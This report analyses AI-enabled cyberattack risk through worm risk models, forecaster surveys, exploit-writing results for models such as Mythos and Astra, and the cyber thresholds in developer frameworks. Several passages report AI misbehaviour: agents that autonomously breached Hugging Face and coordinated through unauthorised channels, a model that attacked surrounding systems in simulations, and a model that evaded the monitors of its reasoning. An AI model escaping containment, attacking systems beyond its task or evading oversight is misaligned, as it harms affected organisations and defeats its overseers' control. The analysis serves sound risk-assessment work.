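Halstead and Righetti chose to study data-damaging worms because a single obstacle, developing what they call an elite exploit, seems to stop most people from launching them. An elite exploit works on more than ten million computers, needs no mistake by the victim and gives the attacker deep control. The people they surveyed broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. If AI could develop these exploits, far more people could launch such worms.

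The argument was stronger in 2017, when WannaCry spread, than it is now. Security software has improved, so a worm would have to be more complex to get past it today. Removing one obstacle might therefore expose others that hardly mattered then.

Their risk model sorts attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to about five top-tier states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are capable by the chance that at least one is willing. If the results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one major worm in a year is

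1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5% for the top states, 1% for individual professional hackers and zero for everyone else. The chance of a worm is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. If AI raises p for the hackers to 20%, the chance of a worm rises to 24%, even though p for the states stays the same.

The model treats each class as a unit that is either capable or not, which can badly understate the risk from a large class. If ten hackers are willing and each has an independent 25% chance of being capable, the chance that at least one can attack is 94%, but the model would put it at 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

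### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the risk directly, in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents had to imagine a study showing that an AI model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards. There are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so in this scenario 2,500 to 25,000 people could gain an ability that only a few states have now.

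The researchers invited 33 people. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters responded in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters responded in a second wave in December and January, after Anthropic had reported on hackers misusing its models.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, with no further AI progress | About 12% | 5% |
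| The same, if the condition is met | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if the condition is met | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The median expert estimates that AI would raise the chance of a $10 billion worm about 3.5-fold, and the median superforecaster estimates about threefold. The two groups disagree much more about the level of risk than about how much AI would raise it.

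The increases are more believable than the dollar figures. Even without AI progress, the respondents expected annual damage at least fifteen times the $650 million average from WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti call these baseline estimates implausible. Tiny chances of enormous losses may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. If that loss is counted as $3 trillion, this small chance adds $3 billion to the expected damage, more than four times the historical average. Yet Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound for a single worm today is $150 billion.

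The 41% comes from only eight experts, whom the researchers chose partly because they were easy to reach. The median of eight answers lies between the fourth and the fifth, so it could move noticeably if one person changed their mind. The experts' agreement about exploits isn't independent support either, because they had read a version of the report that presumably made the same argument, though it left out the authors' own probabilities.

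In Halstead and Righetti's risk model, meeting the condition would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm, a smaller increase in dollars than the survey gives. They count only the first worm because it might lead to either copycat attacks or better defences, and they couldn't model which.

### Why the power grid is different

Unlike a worm attack, which needs one very good exploit, a catastrophic attack on the power grid needs many abilities at once. GovAI's grid study looked at two ways of causing $100 billion of damage: wrecking equipment, and starting a spreading blackout and keeping it going. The main limit is the capacity to organise people with different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, and the study found no single technical obstacle to either method.

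Stuxnet shows that software can be a small share of such an operation's cost. Halstead and Righetti cite figures that put the malware at between a few million and tens of millions of dollars. The head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including human spies and tests on replica centrifuges.

The $100 billion scenario is also far beyond anything on record. It would require about 100 million people to lose power for a week, or about 12,000 times the person-hours without power in the 2015 Ukrainian blackout.

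GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably already pose greater dangers in other areas. The most capable states may be able to do it without AI, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside a war, so it is unclear how helping them with AI would affect the risk. GovAI considers grid attacks that cause $10 billion in losses qualitatively easier, and therefore more useful for setting capability thresholds.

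The lower figure, $10 billion of damage, would be easier to reach but is still far off. At the same cost per person-hour, it would mean a week without power for ten million people, about 1,200 times the person-hours lost in the Ukrainian blackout. The case for the lower figure is that a developer could plausibly see the necessary abilities coming before it had more serious dangers to worry about.

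Accidents can also happen even when states show restraint. The former officials and experts Axios consulted tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. AI could make such accidents more common without making any government more willing to attack.

### SaferAI's models of ordinary attacks

AI may do more damage through ordinary crime than through extreme cases such as worms and blackouts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack for the research organisation SaferAI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

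For each kind, they estimated what the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage would be without AI. They then asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities to find, exploit or fix. Finally, they repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly losses.

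Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to answer about 50 questions, because the model has ten factors and each test contributed tasks at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

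With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest rise for phishing by amateurs. They rose significantly further if the AI could solve every task on the tests. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any model. The simulated experts' reasons for this included a higher risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

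The ransomware model shows how small improvements can compound when no single step is the main obstacle. Eight of its steps each have a baseline chance of success between 50% and 90%, so the chance of succeeding at all eight is about 8%. If AI made success at each step a tenth more likely, that chance would rise to about 17%, although the improvement at any single step would not look alarming in a test.

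Expected losses fell in the other two models, which cover espionage by top states and ransomware against large firms. The explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. The lower losses are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

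Relying on simulated experts also makes the estimated increases in risk less reliable. On the one model that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by only 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Either the human experts' estimates were too high or the estimates for the other eight models are much too low, and there are no real outcomes to check them against. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

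These results also provide little information about the severity ladder, because the models estimate average yearly losses and don't treat rare, enormous losses separately. They are more relevant to the yearly total of ordinary cybercrime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a similar approach to phishing. It splits the threat into variables that someone could monitor over time but doesn't propose a single threshold.

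### Whether AI has met the condition

According to Halstead and Righetti's summary of the survey, the median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026.

Earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits for them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts when Anthropic gave it a set of flaws in Firefox. Mythos produced working exploits for the same flaws 181 times. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first 31 minutes after the patch came out. That work has historically taken days or weeks.

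Mythos also found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) judged that the improvement in exploiting flaws was real and about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in discovering them was unclear. The improvement in exploitation fits the earlier pattern, in which models had lagged at writing exploits. Writing exploits is also the ability that matters most in the GovAI study.

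None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti examined had every feature of an elite exploit. The closest attacked FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on a small fraction of servers. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced these results, but the condition is about moderately skilled individuals. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations and later released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public. Halstead and Righetti still couldn't rule out that a freely available Mythos without safeguards would meet the condition.

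Models have improved since then, and OpenAI has placed Astra at its highest level for cyber ability. The best models may now be skilled enough, which would leave restricted access as the main reason the condition hasn't been met. Restricted access is a much less secure obstacle than a lack of skill, because a theft or another developer's release could remove it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that malicious actors will soon have models that can find unknown vulnerabilities.

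### Harm from real attacks so far

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is the clearest case of AI agents carrying out an attack themselves. According to *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026), OpenAI said its models acted autonomously. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents had been probing Hugging Face's accounts and systems since 13 May. At least 1,200 agents took part. They used zero-days, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

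Rebuilding a third of one company's systems is expensive, but it is hard to see how it could have cost close to $1 billion. The incident matters more as evidence that the rate needs a separate term for accidents. The GovAI model starts with willing attackers, so it leaves out incidents like this one, in which no person or government wanted to attack Hugging Face. The accident term should be based on how often developers run large groups of capable agents and how often those agents escape.

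The incident is also relevant to the grid study, which relies on many skilled people being difficult to coordinate. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI later described unauthorised message boards as central to the breach and called the incident a "warning shot". Cross reports that the agents coordinated through improvised channels, including public wikis. One technology company is a much easier target than hundreds of power facilities, and breaking in is only part of causing a long blackout. Still, a shortage of skilled people may limit attackers less than it did when GovAI's researchers made their assessment.

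People have used AI in attacks too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* reports that on 19 August 2026 CISA warned of hackers using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure, including the kind of equipment that runs water systems and chemical plants. But that summer's attacks on water systems were hardly more severe than earlier ones. AI-written code in an attack doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it. To estimate uplift, an analyst needs to know what the same hackers would have done without AI. The analyst also needs to know how much of the $6.3 billion of AI-enabled fraud that the Consumer Federation of America counted for 2025 would have happened anyway.

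The lack of an AI-enabled catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack had risen from 6% to 20%, there would still be an 80% chance of a year without one, compared with 94% before. One year without such an attack is therefore only weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen. For several years, evidence about attackers' abilities and access will be more informative than the count of catastrophes.

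### Faster repairs and slow updates

Defenders can use the same models. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Firefox's maker, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws, 14 of them serious. Those 14 equal about a fifth of the serious Firefox flaws fixed in the previous year. Finding flaws this way helps defenders more if attackers tend to find the same ones, because each repair then removes a flaw an attacker would have used. But different models and instructions may lead attackers and defenders to different flaws, which would make each repair less useful.

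AI can write a patch quickly, but it does much less to get people to install it. In data from 2008 to 2014 that Halstead and Righetti cite, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Updates are faster now. After serious flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers came to light in 2021, owners patched 80% of servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think owners probably installed these patches faster than average because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. For widely used software in general, they suggest that 90% of installations take between two weeks and three months.

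By comparison, Mythos needed 31 minutes. If users patched a program on 500 million computers as fast as the Exchange servers were patched, up to 40 million could still be exposed after 23 days. A worm wouldn't reach all of those, but in the Lloyd's scenarios where a worm causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion, it infects only tens of millions of computers.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that attackers also have less to lose than defenders when an AI system fails, especially attackers who don't mind collateral damage. An attacker can usually try again if an agent fails, but a hospital causes its own outage if its automated defence shuts down the wrong server.

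Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for between two weeks and three months after a new model's release. They expect defenders to start benefiting later, plausibly six to twelve months after capable tools arrive, as users replace older software with versions that developers have tested with AI. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

Suppose a new model quadruples the rate of severe worms for three months, after which the rate returns to normal. The average over the year is 1.75 times the old rate. If better software instead cuts the rate to half its old level for the remaining nine months, the average is about 1.4 times the old rate. But if a comparably large improvement in models arrives every three months, the rate stays at four times its old level. The timing of releases can therefore matter as much as the long-run balance between attack and defence.

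Survey respondents considered a policy that would give defenders a head start by releasing an unrestricted model to four big software companies and three vetted groups of security testers four months before everyone else. They also considered keeping the model private behind safeguards. The median expert and superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough.

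Respondents also thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Even safeguards that stopped only these attackers could prevent a good deal of harm, because much of the added risk comes from moderately skilled people who can't develop elite exploits today. Safeguards would do less against a state or gang that stole the model and removed its protections.

### Applying the survey to the yearly probabilities

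To adjust the historical figures, an analyst should multiply rates rather than probabilities, because multiplying probabilities can give a result above 100%. For example, multiplying the 30% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by 3.5 gives 105%. Under the Poisson model, a yearly probability p corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − p), so the experts' increase from 12% to 41% means that the rate rises from about 0.13 to 0.53 a year, or roughly fourfold. The superforecasters' rate rises about threefold.

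The increase should apply only to worms, because the survey asked about worms. Two of the six attacks since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion were worms, a rate of 0.118 a year. The other four occurred at a rate of 0.235 a year, which stays the same. If the worm rate quadruples, the total is 0.471 + 0.235 = 0.706 attacks a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 51%.

| Loss of at least | Historical yearly probability | If the survey's condition is met |
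|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30% | 44%–51% |
| $10 billion | 6% | 16%–21% |
| $100 billion | About 1% | 3%–4% |
| $1 trillion | About 0.1% | No adjustment |

The survey applies most directly to the $10 billion row, because respondents estimated the chance of a worm of that size and the one historical case, NotPetya, was a worm. The $100 billion row assumes that such an attack would be a worm and that AI changes how often worms occur but not how much damage each does. Better detection since 2017 would make the true figure lower, but respondents thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident, which would raise it. The $1 trillion row stays the same because the survey covered only worms, which are unlikely to do that much damage.

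If we count each attack at the minimum cost for its step, these changes add roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year to the expected harm. About $2 billion to $3 billion of that comes from attacks costing at least $100 billion, for which there is no historical case. The ranges in the table reflect only the gap between experts and superforecasters. They leave out the uncertainty in the historical figure of 6%, which could be anywhere from 0.1% to 28%. The adjusted figure, three or four times as high, is at least as uncertain.

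The last column also applies only if the condition holds for the whole year. If an analyst gives that a 30% chance, the weighted average for a $10 billion attack is about 10%. This average treats the condition as all or nothing, but AI might help 5% of moderately skilled hackers instead of 25%, or help them only until a developer closed their accounts. Some increase is therefore likely even in the other 70% of cases.

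## Reading the cyber thresholds in company frameworks and laws

Based on the estimates so far, a $10 billion attack has about a 6% chance of happening in a given year, rising to perhaps 16% to 21% if moderately skilled hackers could freely use a model that develops elite exploits. Comparing a threshold with these estimates requires knowing how much harm the threshold is meant to prevent and how much more likely that harm becomes once a model crosses it. Few published thresholds include the amount of harm, and none of those below includes the increase in likelihood.

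### What to look for in a threshold

An analyst should look for the harm a threshold is meant to prevent, the capability that triggers it, the comparison case (what attackers could do without the model), a probability, and the consequence of crossing the threshold. Unless the developer specifies the comparison case, nobody can tell how much of the harm the model would add.

A developer could, hypothetically, promise not to release any model that can write exploits for a worm if the release would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by more than two percentage points over the chance when attackers have only public software. This threshold has all five parts, and people could dispute each of them. They might argue, for example, that two points is too many or that the model would add only half a point. Real thresholds are harder to dispute because they leave out many of these parts.

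| Threshold | Harm to prevent | Capability that triggers it | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | None in the threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same | Develops working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | None in the threshold |
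| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Severe scale", with no figure | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm | Implied by "additional" harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | "Widespread economic damage", for fraud only | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or runs scams at scale | None |
| Amazon | None | Lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
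| Microsoft, High | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, with no figure | Gives meaningful help to attackers of low to medium skill | None |
| California's law, as OpenAI applies it | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Nearly the same as OpenAI's High and Critical | None |

The table has no column for probability because none of the listed frameworks or laws gives one. Anthropic is missing because its policy no longer has a cyber threshold. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft come from a January 2026 comparison by the Frontier Model Forum.

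If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely in-house. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. The Forum describes the consequences of reaching other companies' thresholds only in general terms, as further assessment or extra safeguards.

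### The harm definitions beside the record

Only OpenAI's policy and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) put a dollar figure on the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53 and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of "property damages or losses", from a single incident. OpenAI describes the cyber part of that risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making it much easier for malicious actors to get started. It gives no separate figure for cyber.

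| Loss of at least | Attacks, 2009–2025 | Yearly probability | Harm definition on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6, or 7 with Equifax | 30%, or 34% with Equifax | California's law, as OpenAI applies it |
| $10 billion | 1 | 6% | None |
| $100 billion | 0 | About 1% | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
| $1 trillion | 0 | About 0.1% | None |

Past cyberattacks have caused losses well above $1 billion. The count of attacks that pass this threshold may be too high, though, because it isn't clear that "property damages or losses" includes a supplier's lost sales. Much of the damage from the attacks on CDK and Jaguar Land Rover was lost business.

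The limit of 50 deaths is much harder to reach than the financial limit in the same legal definition. Attacks reach the financial limit every few years, but no known attack has come close to killing 50 people. To reach that number, a single incident would have to kill about as many people as ransomware in American hospitals may have killed among Medicare patients over six years.

OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm, "hundreds of billions of dollars", presumably starts at about $200 billion. Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound for a single worm today is $150 billion, so if they are right, even the worst plausible worm wouldn't meet the threshold. Losses that large appear only in scenarios like the Lloyd's blackout and payments attack.

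OpenAI acknowledges that it chose a high bar. It says it did this to give the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safeguards also address lesser harms. A high bar makes sense if crossing it can stop a company's research. But this one leaves out $10 billion attacks, which the record suggests are several times more likely than attacks that would meet it, and nothing else in the table has a figure at that level either.

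OpenAI's definition can also be read as covering the combined damage from many attacks, because it doesn't require the damage to come from one. The risk OpenAI associates with the High level is an increase in the volume of existing attacks. If ordinary cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 40% rise would add $200 billion and meet the definition without any catastrophe. On this reading, what matters is the yearly total of ordinary cybercrime, and the number of catastrophes hardly matters.

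OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track fit this reading poorly. One criterion is that victims feel the harm immediately, or that nobody can feasibly prevent it once it begins. A year of extra fraud and ransomware is neither sudden nor impossible to remedy. OpenAI would have to say which reading it intends, because one depends on an event that has never happened and the other on an increase in crime that would be hard to distinguish from normal growth.

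### The same triggers for very different harms

OpenAI looks for the same cyber abilities whether the harm at stake is $1 billion or hundreds of billions. In the three-tier cyber section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Tier 2 repeats the central wording of High, adding that the model helps "small organizations", and Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word. OpenAI does not appear to have derived its capability triggers from estimates of harm, because a definition of harm two hundred times lower should have produced different triggers.

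That could be right if one ability made the whole range of losses possible at once. Halstead and Righetti's argument about worms is somewhat similar, because someone who can develop an elite exploit could cause $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, depending on how the worm spreads. Even then, the model would raise the probability of each loss by a different amount, and OpenAI publishes no estimate of either increase.

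Google DeepMind's trigger comes closest to an estimate of harm, because it depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". It has the form of a risk threshold, but the published wording gives no figure for "severe" or for how much expected harm is too much. Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, but one such outcome, breaking into a single well-protected company, can cost a few million dollars or, as with Jaguar Land Rover, about $2.5 billion. Unusually, Meta's third threshold covers fraud, which a test of hacking skill would miss.

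Amazon's threshold is the easiest to connect to an estimate, even though it doesn't specify a harm. It is met when a model would enable a moderately skilled attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. That is close to the condition in Halstead and Righetti's survey. How closely the two match depends on how many such attackers the model would help and whether Amazon's "high-value" vulnerabilities would be good enough for a worm.

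Most company thresholds that mention attackers concern people with little or moderate skill. The Forum notes that frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception, since a model can reach it by helping an expert, well-funded attacker develop new strategies against well-defended targets. WannaCry and NotPetya both came from states, so the record since 2009 mostly concerns attackers whom the thresholds largely don't cover. Focusing on less skilled attackers can still be sensible, because AI would change more for people who can't develop elite exploits than for states, which already can.

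So OpenAI's definition of severe harm is on the scale of the extreme scenarios, while the law's $1 billion matches losses that have already happened. The capability triggers aren't tied to either level of harm. They describe skills, and nothing published connects those skills to how often attacks of a given size would follow. The Forum does suggest studying past attacks, such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm of 1988, to help imagine worst cases, but not to estimate how often such attacks happen.

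### The missing comparison case

When OpenAI decides whether to track a type of risk, one test is whether the harm is "net new", meaning that it would be impossible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost with the tools available in about 2021. A Russian agency was already able to release NotPetya in 2017, so if a model helped the same agency do it again, the harm would not be net new. If a model helped a lone hacker do it, the harm would be net new, but the damage would still fall far short of "severe".

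The text of OpenAI's biological threshold includes the 2021 comparison, but the text of its cyber thresholds does not. The Critical cyber threshold describes only what the model can do, so a model could reach it even if every hacker already had an equally capable model.

The choice of baseline year matters more as models spread. A model that finds zero-days gives attackers a great deal of help compared with what they had in 2021, but almost no extra help if they can already download a similar model for free. A 2021 baseline includes all the risk that AI has added since then, while a current baseline includes only what one more release would add. Both are useful, but a developer that always used the current baseline could find every release nearly harmless while the total risk kept rising.

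Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this problem. If the total risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own model adds little, the company must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. But these requirements apply to the catastrophic risks the policy covers, and cyber isn't one of its listed thresholds.

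### Anthropic's restrictions without a threshold

The Forum's January comparison still listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in settings where people rely on them heavily, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic (2026) mentions no new cyber threshold in its description of the changes up to version 3.3. Version 3.4 was the latest version listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

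Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figures. Even a $100 billion attack might not qualify, since Hurricane Ian cost about that much without destabilizing global systems. Anthropic covers the California law's lower figures in separate documents.

Anthropic restricts its models' hacking abilities anyway. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, but that security professionals can apply for three levels of fuller access. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model in November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could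 extend the delay if progress was not satisfactory by January.

A company that blocks most cyber work and delays a model over hacking is behaving as if it had a threshold. Leaving that threshold unwritten has some advantages, since a fixed threshold can go out of date. The Forum points out that an ability that is advanced today may be ordinary defensive practice later. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has followed a rule it hasn't published, or predict which test result would cause the next delay or end the current one.

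### Why developers don't give probabilities

Developers find it easier to measure abilities than future risk, but the Forum's report shows that many steps between the two are missing. Companies set thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help from a model, and the Forum says they have to use judgement to decide what those words mean. Several thresholds describe the target as having state-of-the-art security, but companies have no agreed definition of that term. They also haven't settled whether to count small gains spread over many novices or only a large gain for one attacker.

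Even good measurements of a model's ability don't fully show how much risk it poses. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for testing attacks, may have no defenders trying to stop the model. A model may have seen a test's answers during training, and once models score near the maximum, the test can't measure further improvement. The Forum lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question, and nobody has published a numerical estimate.

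These are good reasons to distrust a precise probability, but weaker reasons to publish none, because anyone who sets a capability threshold has already made a judgement about risk. OpenAI's High threshold starts at attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, which implies that a model able to attack only weaker targets is safe enough without the safeguards required at High. A probability range, such as 1% to 10% a year, would show how uncertain that judgement is. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for cyber risks. It has not published those estimates, whether because they are too poor or for some other reason.

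Vague wording is itself a problem, because careful readers can disagree about whether a model needs safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 text, calls High "pretty vague" and Critical "extremely high". It raises the concern that AI could make human hackers much more effective before it automates anything, and that such a model would fall below High. But OpenAI's wording introduces automation with "including", as one way of removing bottlenecks, so the policy might cover that case.

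The commentary also describes cyber misuse as fairly low-stakes when a company can withdraw its model, because small misuse would probably come to light before large misuse. This is plausible for fraud but less reassuring for worms, because a hacker needs the model only until the exploit works. Withdrawing the model after the worm's release would not slow the worm.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

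OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, but the announcement gave no scores. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

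A company that says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold is describing its evidence without estimating the odds. It might be 60% sure the model is below the threshold, or 98% sure. OpenAI generally treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. This caution is sensible because a test shows the least a model can do, and someone with better tools may get more out of it later.

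By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from further evidence that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built the harder test of twenty recent flaws. Used by experts, Astra also took over a computer through a well-defended browser, escaping the barrier meant to contain web pages. In an operating system, it combined several new flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

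This is strong evidence of skill but less direct evidence about the attacks that would cause the most harm. The browser attack started when the browser opened a file, and the operating-system attack started from an account on the machine. Neither would let a worm spread by itself, so neither is an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense. A model this capable might well be able to develop one, but the Critical threshold doesn't require it to, and the published results don't show that it did.

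The published comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how fast OpenAI's models are improving. It doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better hackers would do with Astra than with the tools they already have.

OpenAI's policy called for a halt in development until the company had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI halted only part of its development, pausing work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements and letting other work continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a significant number of tasks and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Some of the pauses were a response to the break-in at Hugging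 Face, which involved other models, so not all of them resulted from the threshold.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new controls used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

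Whether this satisfied the policy depends on how one reads "until". A developer that writes its own standard can end a halt as soon as it has written one. The standard OpenAI described on 1 September required safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using Astra for certain attacks and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, but it set no maximum failure rate.

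OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with its most advanced cyber features limited to selected users. OpenAI had judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while Sol tried in 56% of runs.

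These numbers don't measure the probability of harm. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further protections, including software that screens conversations and tighter limits on suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. But the overview also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to.

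None of the four announcements from 7 August to 3 September gives an estimate of how likely severe harm was before or after the safeguards, so readers can't judge whether 27 days was too long or too short. The adjusted probabilities given earlier are for a model that anyone can download without safeguards. OpenAI would know far more than outsiders about how much its safeguards reduce those probabilities.

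OpenAI is rewriting the policy and had apparently not published a new version by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. Its long-term goal is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. An aircraft maker can argue that its aircraft meet the regulator's limit on dangerous failures. OpenAI's 2025 policy sets no such limit for cyberattacks, so a safety case for a model like Astra would have no comparable limit to meet.

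## Setting a threshold from a distribution of harm

Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer can base a capability threshold on harm. The developer decides how much risk is too much, traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold, and a test result that reaches it would make the developer act. In 2024, when Koessler and colleagues wrote, developers mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict.

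Choosing the limit before testing the model helps, because a company that has just paid to train a model has an incentive to find its risk acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps, which makes the total harder to manipulate. They still want the limit to inform the capability threshold, not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

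### Three ways to write the limit

A developer could limit the expected harm that a release adds, for instance to $1 billion a year. The limit would cover every kind of attack, from phishing to worms. The same limit could apply to biological risks, so the developer wouldn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. The developer could also subtract any harm the model prevents.

Another option is to limit the probability of one very large event. For example, a release might be allowed to raise the yearly chance of an attack causing more than $10 billion in losses by at most two percentage points. The best argument for this design is that the chance of a loss above $10 billion doesn't depend on where the analyst cuts off the largest losses, as any estimate of expected harm does when the distribution has a heavy tail. This design also distinguishes a certain loss of $1 billion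 from a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which have the same expected harm.

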